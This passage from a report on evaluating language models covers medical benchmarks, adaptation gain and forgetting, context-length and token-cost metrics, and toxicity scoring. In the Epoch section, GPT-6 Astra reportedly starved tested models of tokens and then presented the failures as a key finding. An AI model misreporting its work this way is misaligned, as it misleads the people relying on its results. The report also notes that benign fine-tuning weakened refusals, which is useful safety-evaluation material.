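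Miller and colleagues did find weaker correlations in some cases, including CIFAR-10-C, which adds artificial damage such as blur to the pictures, and Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. The Camelyon17 exception is a problem because people would like to rely on an old score when they use a model in a new hospital.

Language model developers choose their own training data, so that data may already cover a field that is new to the evaluator. A high score on medical questions could come from robustness or from training on a lot of medical text. An overall score can also hide strengths in particular fields. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's model leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the research group Epoch AI's general index, but trails it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version.

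### Exam questions and clinical tasks

Many evaluators test a model's medical ability with exam questions, which are easy to score. An exam question gives the candidate the relevant facts and a list of options that always includes the right answer. A doctor reading a patient's file has to find the relevant facts among abbreviations, errors and old test results.

Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, compared 61 models on 19 medical benchmarks with checkable answers, including exam questions and calculations. They then gave some of the better models open-ended tasks. One of these was HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians to grade replies in conversations about health. Automated judges scored the replies. Eight models appear both in the top 12 on the checkable benchmarks and in the results for open-ended tasks. The table ranks them among themselves:

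| Model | Checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 1 |
| GLM 4.7 | 5 | 8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6 | 5 |
| Baichuan M3 | 7 | 3 |
| gpt-oss 120b | 8 | 4 |

Of the 28 pairs, 12 keep their order and 16 reverse it, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.14. Among these models, the first ranking does not help predict the second. The open-ended tests also covered four weaker models from outside the top 12. Of the 32 pairs that match one of these four with one of the eight, 30 keep their order. The checkable questions therefore separated strong models from weak ones but did not identify the best of the strong ones.

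Some of the reshuffling may come from the judges. A small GPT-5 model helped grade nearly all the open-ended tasks, and two GPT models ranked highest. Warner and colleagues used a second judge from another company on most tasks to limit bias toward models from a judge's own company. They also noticed that some new models can correct poor reference answers, and a judge could easily mark those corrections as mistakes.

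Making an exam harder doesn't make it more like clinical work. Average accuracy was 78.4% on MedQA, a widely used set of exam questions, but only about 24% on MedXpertQA, which is designed to test expert-level reasoning. MedXpertQA leaves more room to compare future models, but its questions still have fixed answers, so a low score doesn't show whether a model can write a usable treatment plan.

### Measuring what adaptation gains and loses

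Developers can adapt a model by training it on a large body of text from the field, by fine-tuning it on worked examples, or both. Putting reference material in the prompt also helps, but it leaves the model itself unchanged. After further training, evaluators need at least two numbers:

adaptation gain = A_target(after) − A_target(before)

forgetting = A_general(before) − A_general(after)

Suppose training on medical text raises a model's accuracy on medical questions from 50% to 65%, while its accuracy on general questions falls from 70% to 64%. The adaptation gain is 15 points and the forgetting is 6. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much of the model's work is medical. If the medical share is w, the change in overall accuracy is

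15w − 6(1 − w) = 21w − 6

which is positive when w is above 2/7, or about 29%. For a medical publisher whose questions are 80% medical, overall accuracy rises from 54% to 64.8%. For a general help desk with 10% medical questions, it falls from 68% to 64.1%.

The help desk might still want the adapted model if medical mistakes are more serious. If 10% of questions are medical, the two models are equally good when a medical error is 3.6 times as serious as any other. The help desk could also keep both models and send each question to the better one, which would give 65% accuracy on medical questions and 70% on the rest if the sorting were perfect. Neither model is good enough for a clinic that needs 90% accuracy.

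When developers train a model on several fields in turn, they can also measure how each round affects the other fields. Forward transfer is how much earlier training helps with a field the model has not yet trained on. Backward transfer is how later training changes its performance on fields it has already learned. Let R(i, j) be the accuracy on field j after training on the first i of T fields, with R(0, j) as the starting accuracy:

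forward transfer = [1/(T − 1)] Σ (R(j − 1, j) − R(0, j)), for j = 2 to T

backward transfer = [1/(T − 1)] Σ (R(T, j) − R(j, j)), for j = 1 to T − 1

Take a model that trains on medicine, then law, then finance:

| Training so far | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Medicine | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| Medicine and law | 62% | 60% | 46% |
| All three | 59% | 61% | 58% |

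The law score had risen 3 points before the model was trained on law, and the finance score had risen 6 before it was trained on finance, so forward transfer is the average, 4.5 points. In the rounds after each field's own training, the medicine score fell 6 points and the law score rose 1, so backward transfer is −2.5. This average doesn't show the larger loss in medicine, which a hospital would want to see separately.

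### Medical models against the models they came from

Properly measuring the gain from adapting a model requires comparing it with its own base model. Developers of medical models often compared them with unrelated models instead, or used a prompt that suited only the medical model. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) tested ten medical language models against the general models they came from. Several of the medical models had been trained on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research.

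The researchers used 22 sets of questions, eight of them based on clinical notes. For each model, they tried up to 110 combinations of prompt format and solved examples and kept the one that did best on separate validation questions. They then resampled the test questions 10,000 times to estimate how much the difference in accuracy could vary by chance. They counted a medical model as better only if the 95% confidence interval for its gain was entirely above zero.

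| Test | Medical model better | No clear difference | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no solved examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| The same, with the answer restricted to a letter | 16.9% | 68.5% | 14.6% |
| Clinical notes, three solved examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical knowledge, after fine-tuning both models | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning both models | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

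Restricting the answer to a letter more than halved the losses on medical knowledge, so much of the damage seems to have been to how the models answered rather than to what they knew. When the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on a dataset's own training questions, much as in train-before-test, the medical models no longer lost on medical knowledge. But their average gain was only 1.6 points, and on clinical notes the two models in a pair almost never differed clearly.

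Jeong and colleagues also showed how easily a developer could reach the opposite conclusion. When they chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and ignored whether differences in scores could be due to chance, the model's win rate on medical knowledge rose from 9.0% to 74.2%.

Those models came from early general models such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, and newer medical models seem to do better. Warner and colleagues tested six of them and found that medical fine-tuning improved almost all results. Their scoring was less strict than Jeong and colleagues' free-text scoring, which may explain part of the difference. They had noticed that medically tuned models often gave correct answers in an unexpected form, so they wrote a grading program that accepts the letter, the text of the option or both.

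However, *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several medical models with strong gains on exam-style questions did worse than their base models on MR-Bench, a new test meant to be closer to real clinical records. Among the open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the general-purpose Qwen3-8B had the highest average accuracy, at 43.6%. The medical models probably fell behind because developers had tuned them mostly on exam questions and synthetic data. One of these models, MedGemma-4B, is also among the six in *Medmarks*, so whether an adaptation counts as a success can apparently depend on which medical test is used.

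### Predicting the gain before paying for it

Fine-tuning every candidate model takes a lot of compute, so developers would like to predict the results of fine-tuning from scores they already have. In Zhang and colleagues' work on train-before-test, perplexity predicted the rankings of base models fairly well. But their models differed greatly in size, and larger models tend to have both lower perplexity and better results.

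Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, removed that advantage by training 50 variants of one model with a billion parameters. The variants differed in their training data and in the task they practised, such as predicting the next token or filling in missing stretches of text. The researchers fine-tuned them all for three kinds of task, then checked how often an earlier score had picked the better model in each of the 1,225 pairs:

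| Predictor | Common sense | Answering from retrieved text | Answering from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on missing stretches of text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score with five solved examples, using retrieved text | 70% | 77% | 70% |

Ordinary perplexity did worse than chance at predicting which of two model variants would adapt better. It probably underrated variants that had been trained to fill in gaps and later adapted well. A program trained to combine five such predictors was right 73% to 75% of the time on variants it had not seen. That may be good enough for discarding poor candidates, but it still picks the wrong variant in about a quarter of pairs. These results all come from small models, and the errors were most common when the two variants ended up performing similarly, which is also when a wrong choice matters least.

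The choice of training data matters as well as the choice of model. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 base models and ten datasets. Training text that already had low perplexity for the base model tended to produce larger gains, and perplexity predicted gains better than the similarity of subject between the training data and the test. Zeng and colleagues used perplexity differently, measuring it on general text to compare models. If the pattern extends to specialised fields, adaptation may help least where the text is most unfamiliar to the model, which is often where people need it most. The study doesn't test this directly, because its datasets were general instructions, code, mathematics and ordinary questions.

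Training on a thousand examples from FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, lowered scores on most benchmarks but raised them on one whose questions resembled FLAN's. It took about five separate factors to account for 90% of the variation in how fine-tuning changed the scores. A single number for general ability may therefore rank models well, as Zhang and colleagues found, but not be enough to describe how training changes them.

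### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Forgetting can also affect a model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, without trying to make the model less safe. They gave it 330 harmful requests before and after. An automated judge rated 0.3% of the replies as seriously harmful before fine-tuning and 16.1% afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo also complied with more harmful requests after similar fine-tuning.

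Both models are long out of date, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current ones. But the result is a good reason not to assume that an adapted model is as safe as the original. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own contracts and tests it only on contracts could see accuracy rise without noticing that the model had stopped refusing requests for malware. The company should give both versions the same harmful requests and report the difference alongside the gain in accuracy. It should also check for over-refusal, since training can make a model refuse more often or less often.

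### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has compared models' scores on its general index with their results on tasks from its own work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, about the same background information as a new employee, one attempt at each task and no human help.

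In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a model's score is the share of items its work met on the checklist Epoch would use for an employee's work. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, which Hong, Burnham and Bye count as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised each piece of work. The unmet items can also be the most important ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

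With only 11 tasks, these averages are imprecise. If the difference between two models' scores varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference would have a standard error of about 7.5 points and, adjusted for the small number of tasks, a 95% margin of error of about 17 points. A tie at 65% is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good at such work.

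In November, Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Fable and Astra lead Epoch's general index, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the standard for an employee.

Models that are level on the index can still differ on particular kinds of work. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first but describes it as bad at software engineering. According to *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Astra improved most on tasks that test alignment, scoring 37.6% against Fable's 9.3%. Much of the improvement came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which Astra asked permission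 before acting and kept personal data private. An insurer and a research group could reasonably prefer different models, even though the models are level on the general index.

A general score is useful for drawing up a shortlist, since large differences usually carry over to related work. It is a poor way to choose between models with similar scores, and it can't establish that any of them is good enough to use unsupervised. Epoch did find one task it could partly hand over, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch removed that task from the test, so the 65% average covers only work the models had not already mastered.

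## How well, and at what cost, a model uses the text it is given

"Context efficiency" has no agreed meaning. People use the term when a model has to work from text in its prompt, such as a contract or a product manual. Supplying text this way is often cheaper than fine-tuning the model for a new field. The term can mean how long a text the model can handle before its results get worse, how well it learns from unfamiliar material, or how good its results are for the number of tokens it uses. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another, so evaluators need to say which they have measured.

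### How long a text a model can handle

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it accepts. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* lists a window of one million tokens, enough for several long novels. But a model may accept a text without using all of it well. Effective context length is the longest input at which performance stays above a set level:

effective length = the largest L for which S(ℓ) ≥ t at every tested length ℓ up to L

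Here S(ℓ) is the score on inputs of ℓ tokens, and t is the threshold.

RULER, a 2024 benchmark from the chipmaker NVIDIA, made this measure popular. Its tasks include finding planted facts in filler text, and its threshold is 85.6%, an older model's score on 4,000-token inputs. Every model in the original study had an advertised window of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half stayed above the threshold at that length. NoLiMa (2025) made the search harder by removing words shared by the question and the planted fact. For example, the text might mention that someone lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would be who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

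NoLiMa's threshold is 85% of the model's own score on short texts. Suppose a model scores 96% at 4,000 tokens, 90% at 32,000, 82% at 128,000 and 60% at a million. Its effective length is 32,000 tokens with RULER's threshold but 128,000 with NoLiMa's, which is 81.6% for this model. A relative threshold can also make a weak model look good. A model that scores 40% on short texts and 36% on long ones meets NoLiMa's threshold because it keeps 90% of its short-text score, even though it gets most answers wrong.

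The models in those studies are long out of date, and newer ones have improved quickly. According to 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026), a Chinese news report, Tencent's finished Hy4 scored 88.86 in November on the ultra-long-context test of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark. The preview version had scored 47.87 despite its million-token window. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max scored 77.80, up from 44.38 for its predecessor.

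An earlier Tencent model, Hy3, is an even clearer example of why the size of the context window is a poor guide to how well a model uses its text. The finished version kept the preview's architecture and 256,000-token window but had better training data and more reinforcement learning. Its score on MRCR, a test of long conversations, rose from 42.9% to 75.1%, according to 字母榜's *混元3正式版拿了高分，腾讯全家桶可以放心用了* (2026). These are overall scores, so they don't show the length at which performance starts to drop.

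### Learning from new material

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, built CL-bench to test whether a model can learn a set of rules from a long text and apply them, which is harder than finding a sentence in it. The benchmark has 500 contexts, 1,899 tasks and 31,607 scoring criteria. Experts spent an average of about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. They invented material (such as the laws of a fictional country), altered real documents, or chose subjects so new or obscure that models had probably not seen them in training. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so the scores depend almost entirely on the text in the prompt.

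A task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of the task's criteria. In one simplified example, the context is the manual for a fleet of delivery drones, and a user demands an urgent delivery of hazardous material using a function that skips the safety checks. The manual contains no such function. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it, but its alternative plan left out the required airspace request and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. The answer met two of the four criteria, so it got no credit.

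In February 2026, ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. These figures may understate the quality of the answers, because a task counts as solved only if the model meets every criterion. Tasks have about 17 criteria on average, so a model that meets each one with probability q, independently of the others, solves a typical task with probability q¹⁷, which is 17% when q is 0.90 and 24% when q is 0.92. Mistakes tend to occur together, so this doesn't show that the models met 90% of the criteria, but it does show how the rule can turn a small difference in quality into a large difference in score. The rule suits a safety procedure, where one missing step can ruin the whole plan, better than a report that someone will edit anyway.

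The rule also magnifies errors by the automated judge, which was GPT-5.1. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of the criteria that an answer meets, it will fail a perfect answer to a 17-criterion task about 16% of the time. Dou and colleagues found that two other models agreed with the judge more than 90% of the time, and that human checkers found it more than 90% accurate on 100 answers. If those figures count whole tasks, they are weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy than they seem, because a judge that marked every answer as failing would be right more than 80% of the time.

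The score may measure more than learning, since a model could learn a fictional legal system perfectly and still fail for formatting its judgment incorrectly. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, many of which had more than one fault, 55.3% ignored something in the context, 61.5% misused something in it, and 35.3% broke formatting instructions.

Every model that Dou and colleagues examined solved a smaller share of tasks as inputs got longer. Part of this drop may be because the longer tasks were harder. In the hardest category, where models have to discover patterns in data or work within a simulation, inputs average 16,700 tokens, compared with 10,400 overall. RULER avoids this problem by keeping the task the same and adding filler to lengthen the input.

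By July 2026 the scores had barely moved. Tencent's own figures, reproduced by 字母榜, were 24.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for Hy3. With 1,899 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about 2 points either way, and more because some tasks share a context, so a one-point gap doesn't show which model is better. Anthropic and Tencent have both released newer models since. Hy3 scored 17.0% on CL-bench Life, a companion test that, according to Epoch AI, has 405 tasks drawn from everyday messages, scattered notes and activity records.

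Hy3 scored 75.1% on MRCR but 23.8% on CL-bench, partly because the two tests use different scoring rules. Even so, a good score on a long-text test is not enough reason to expect a model can follow an unfamiliar manual.

### Getting the same answer from less text

Longer prompts cost more, so developers often shorten the material before the model sees it. They may retrieve only the sentences that seem relevant, or have a model write a summary that later questions can reuse. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Efficiency Frontier*, compare these methods by spreading the cost of preparation over the questions that benefit from it:

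effective tokens = tokens per question + preparation tokens / N

N is the number of questions that reuse the prepared text. If summarizing a document takes 1,800 tokens and each question then takes 406, the average per question, including the summary, is 2,206 tokens for one question, 586 for ten, and 424 for a hundred. If retrieval takes 566 tokens per question with no preparation, summarizing uses fewer tokens in total from the twelfth question onwards.

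To measure the quality of the answers, they use F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with a reference answer. Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the model answers "physicist Marie Curie", precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.8.

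Shen and colleagues tried the methods on 5,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages while ignoring irrelevant ones. GPT-5.4 mini answered all of them. These are the main results when 100 questions share the cost of preparation:

| Text in the prompt | F1 | Effective tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved sentences | 0.78 | 566 |
| Summary, 2.5 times shorter | 0.78 | 424 |
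| Summary, half the length | 0.80 | 584 |
| Full text | 0.82 | 1,308 |

The shorter summary matched retrieval while using 25% fewer tokens. The longer one cost 55% less than the full text but scored 2 F1 points lower. For a single question, though, retrieval was the cheapest way to reach 0.78.

The hundredfold reuse was calculated, because HotpotQA supplies a separate set of passages with each question. The experiment therefore doesn't test how well one summary would work for a hundred different questions, some about details the summary omits. The full texts are also around 1,300 tokens long, which is tiny compared with current context windows.

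Token counts can also be a poor guide to cost. Hy3's listed prices per million tokens are 1 yuan for input, 4 yuan for output, and 0.25 yuan for input stored from an earlier request. At those prices, rereading a stored text of 1,308 tokens costs about as much as reading 327 new ones. For a document that many people ask about, sending the full text each time could therefore be cheaper than retrieving 566 new tokens per question, as well as more accurate.

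### How units can decide the winner

Shen and colleagues combine quality and cost in one score:

score = w × F1 − (1 − w) × log(effective tokens)

The weight w runs from 0, where only cost matters, to 1, where only quality matters. Because of the logarithm, going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens increases the cost term as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000.

Take one method with an F1 of 0.70 at 1,000 tokens and another with 0.75 at 2,000. With natural logarithms, the costlier method wins if

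0.05w > (1 − w) × ln 2

which means that w must exceed about 0.93. If we write the same F1 scores as 70 and 75, the left side becomes 5w, and the costlier method wins whenever w exceeds about 0.12. Nothing about the methods has changed. The base of the logarithm matters as well, since with base 10 and F1 from 0 to 1 the threshold is about 0.86.

The paper's tables give F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a weight of 0.5 is far from an equal balance between F1 and token count. The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithm, but if it is the natural logarithm, halving the tokens counts as much as raising F1 by 0.69. A method with an F1 of 0.10 at 500 tokens would then rank above one with an F1 of 0.75 at 1,000.

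Shen and colleagues avoid most of this problem by trying the whole range of weights and recording which method wins at each. Different units would change the weights at which the winner changes, but the same methods would win in the same order. If a company published only one combined score, readers would need to know the weight, the scale and the base to interpret it, and would still have to decide whether that trade-off between quality and cost was sensible.

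### Tokens spent on reasoning

Many models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and users normally pay for those tokens. Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, measure this with 200 problems in mathematics, programming and science. The current version of their benchmark covers 37 combinations of model and reasoning setting, including 2026 models. Cost per solved task is the cost of the whole run, failures included, divided by the number of problems solved:

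| Model and setting | Solved, of 200 | Average tokens | Cost of run | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 180 | 13,271 | $79.60 | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 172 | 4,692 | $28.20 | $0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 169 | 28,582 | $142.90 | $0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, max | 165 | 83,585 | $4.70 | $0.03 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 164 | 3,177 | $9.50 | $0.06 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83 | 3,776 | $0.30 | under $0.01 |

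DeepSeek's model used 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 for nearly the same accuracy, but its run cost half as much because its tokens are much cheaper. Users would still wait longer for its answers if both models ran on the same hardware and generated tokens at the same speed. The gaps are probably wider than on ordinary work, since Du and colleagues chose problems on which the models' output lengths differed most.

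Cost per solved task can also mislead. Gemma has by far the lowest, but it solved fewer than half the problems. The cost of each additional solution is useful for choosing between the two GPT-5.5 settings. The higher setting solved eight more problems for $51.40 more, or about $6.40 each, which is well worth paying if a solution saves an engineer an hour, but not if it answers a quiz question.

Du and colleagues combine accuracy and length in a score of their own, and they state its units:

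OckScore = accuracy − 10 × ln(average tokens/10,000 + 1)

Accuracy here is measured from 0 to 100. With a multiplier of 10, GPT-5.5 scores 82.2 on its medium setting and 81.6 on extra high, but the order would reverse if the multiplier were below about 8.7. The overall ranking changed little for multipliers between 5 and 15, but this doesn't help someone choosing between these two settings.

OckBench's earlier efficiency measure was worse because this kind of ratio favors models that stop early. *Tokens are Not to Be Multiplied without Necessity* (2025) divided tokens by accuracy and ranked GPT-4o as the most efficient model, although it got only 38.5% of the mathematics problems right. GPT-4o used about 15 tokens per percentage point of accuracy, while GPT-5 used 47 and got 78% right.

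Token price is an even poorer guide to cost when models work as agents, because they may take many steps. 雷峰网's *实测丨GPT 6.1 Sol 硬刚 Sonnet 5.5* describes a 3.5-fold difference in the cost of an agent task between two models with the same token price. On a code-quality benchmark listed by the data company Snorkel AI, Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort solved 14.3% of 196 checkpoints by the strictest measure, at $0.99 per checkpoint. GPT-6 Astra at extra high effort solved 16.3%, at $3.87 per checkpoint. The four extra checkpoints it solved cost about $141 each, and the difference could easily be luck. By a looser measure, the cheaper model was ahead, 74.0% to 69.4%. The models also ran in different coding tools, so these costs are for the model and tool together.

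### When cost is part of the ability

Du and colleagues argue that token efficiency is part of a model's intelligence and that evaluators should score it alongside accuracy. This is reasonable when the job has a limit. A model that needs ten minutes to answer an emergency call can't do that job, however good its answer. It is also reasonable when comparing ways to shorten a prompt, since their purpose is to save tokens.

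A time limit can also affect an accuracy score. 快科技 reports that Alibaba's previous Qwen model ran out of time on 69.23% of the tests in SuperCLUE's agent programming benchmark. Qwen4-Max finished them all and scored 15.38 points higher. Some of that gain may come from speed rather than skill, and a second run without the time limit would help separate the two.

When evaluators want to know whether a model can do something at all, they should report cost separately from the score. If a model finds a serious software flaw for $500, penalizing it for using too many tokens would understate what it can do. A score that includes price would also soon be out of date, because prices change much faster than the difficulty of a test. Qwen4-Max's average cost per SuperCLUE question, for example, was about 87% lower than its predecessor's.

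Reports usually help people choose a model most when they give accuracy at several budgets, with the cost next to each result. HELM, for example, reported efficiency separately. Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on tasks from real users, marks the Pareto frontier, the models that no other model beats on performance without costing more. According to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯混元Hy4拿下Arena中国模型第一，实验室排名全球第五但单模型列第13* (2026), Hy4 ranked 13th on performance in November but was on the frontier, with a median cost of $0.57 per task. Kimi K3.1 Pro's top setting cost about $1.47.

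Anyone planning a budget should ask for the average cost per task as well as the median, because the average determines the total bill. If nine tasks cost $0.50 each and a tenth gets stuck and costs $20, the median is $0.50 but the average is $2.45.

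## What toxicity scores measure

Toxic text is hard to count because people disagree about what is toxic and nobody can read everything a model writes. For most of the past decade, researchers have relied on classifiers, which are models that sort texts into categories. A toxicity classifier gives each text a toxicity score for how rude, hateful or threatening it is.

### Twenty-five continuations per prompt

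Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) set out the standard procedure in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They collected 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, with equal numbers from four bands of toxicity score, and cut each sentence in half. The model under test gets the first half as a prompt and continues it 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time. A classifier then scores every continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1.

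Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. For two prompts whose worst continuations scored 0.3 and 0.7, the expected maximum toxicity would be 0.5 and the toxicity probability 50%. For the original GPT-3, the figures were 0.52 and 50% on harmless prompts, and 0.75 and 87% on toxic ones.

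This doesn't mean that half of what GPT-3 wrote after a harmless prompt was toxic. If each continuation has probability p of being toxic, independently of the others, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is 2%, this comes to about 10% for five attempts, 40% for 25 and 87% for 100. Results are therefore comparable only between studies that used the same number of attempts. HELM used five, and *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual test of the same kind, used ten. The expected maximum also rises with the number of attempts. For GPT-2 writing without a prompt, it was 0.44 over 25 attempts and 0.65 over 100.

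Even Gehman and colleagues' own comparison of ways to make GPT-2 less toxic has this problem. Further training on non-toxic text cut the toxicity probability on harmless prompts from 48% to 23%. PPLM, which steers the model as it writes, cut it to 17%, but was so slow that they sampled only ten continuations per prompt instead of 25. With 25, the toxicity probability for PPLM could have been as high as 37%, so these percentages don't show which method worked better.

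Toxic text also tends to come from particular prompts. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) sampled one GPT-2 continuation per prompt and found that 4.2% of continuations of harmless prompts scored as toxic. If every prompt carried that risk, 25 attempts would produce at least one toxic continuation for 66% of prompts, well above the 48% that Gehman and colleagues found. The classifier had changed between the two studies, but the concentration of toxic text in certain prompts probably explains much of the gap. Gehman and colleagues identified 1,225 prompts that led all five of their unmodified models to produce text with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. Some of these prompts looked innocent but contained an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of".

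For someone who reads a single reply, the rate of toxicity per reply is what matters. For a writing assistant that offers dozens of suggestions a day, the chance that at least one of them is toxic also matters. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on an early Google language model, warns that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem for an application.

### What Perspective scores

All of these studies used Perspective API as their classifier. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the free online service in 2017 to help moderators find comments to review. A member of the team told Tech Brew (2023) that they had been thinking about "people talking to each other", and that the API's use on language models came later. The service closes on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and offers no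 direct help with moving to another.

Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's toxicity ratings with their own judgements. The two agreed on 88% of 100 web documents and 80% of 100 GPT-2 outputs. The difference could be chance with samples this small, but the correlation also fell, from 0.83 for the web documents to 0.65 for the GPT-2 outputs.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, including 61 that use it to evaluate language models. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, they argue that the tool was never fit for such a central role. They follow the steps from concept to score that Wallach and colleagues recommend, and find faults at nearly every step, starting with the definition of toxicity.

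Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to drive people out of a discussion. But its instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if it met either condition. A crude joke that kept everyone in the conversation could therefore be labeled toxic without meeting the definition. The idea that toxicity drives people away is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there.

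Perspective also scores each text without information about who wrote it or what came before, so it may give a high toxicity score to a text that repeats an insult to condemn it. It scores only the first 501 characters, a limit that is not in its published documentation. This doesn't affect a 20-token continuation, but an insult in the third paragraph of a chatbot's answer would probably not change the score.

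The score itself is easy to misread. Gehman and colleagues treated it as a probability, so that 0.9 would mean a 90% chance that the text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reply that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, which is far from true of ordinary writing. Suppose that a score s is the correct probability for such a dataset. If only a share π of the texts in use are toxic, but the toxic and harmless texts are otherwise of the same kinds, Bayes' theorem gives

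real odds = s/(1 − s) × π/(1 − π)

If a classifier's scores are calibrated on data that is half toxic, but only 5% of the texts it scores are toxic, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.47, which is a probability of 32%. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the probability is 5%. Most texts just above the cut-off would then be harmless, and the less often a model writes toxic text, the larger the share of its flagged outputs that would be false alarms.

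Many researchers have used Perspective's toxicity score to measure something else, such as hate speech or political incivility. In one study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Perspective's F1 against human judgements of incivility in congressional tweets was at most 0.33 at any cut-off. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that people also flagged with the share of texts flagged by people that the classifier caught. If those shares were equal, about two thirds of the tweets Perspective flagged would be civil, and it would miss about two thirds of the uncivil ones. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, also found it inadequate for judging civility in news. These results are evidence against using Perspective for political speech, but they don't show that it fails on the comments it was meant for.

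### The same text, scored again

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without giving users version numbers or announcing every change. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts. They report that the number of RealToxicityPrompts prompts scored as toxic had fallen by 49% since 2020, although the counts in their table, 21,744 and 11,676, give 46%. The number of full sentences in the top quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to about 5,000, including any that had moved up from lower scores.

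Pozzobon (2023) reports that GPT-3's expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts fell from 0.75 to 0.62 when the same outputs were scored with a later version of the classifier. Anyone who compared a new model's 2023 score with the published 0.75 would have seen an improvement that came from the change in classifier.

In less than six months, HELM's leaderboard was comparing toxicity scores from different versions of the Perspective API, because its team had scored some models earlier than others. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models with the same version. The share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

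A 12-place move overstates the change, because after rescoring the models from 17th to 34th place all had shares between 8.3% and 10.1%. With 5,000 outputs per model, the margin of error is about ±0.8 points, and probably more because five outputs share each prompt, so many of those models were too close to rank reliably. The least toxic models mostly kept their positions.

### Dialects, identities and languages

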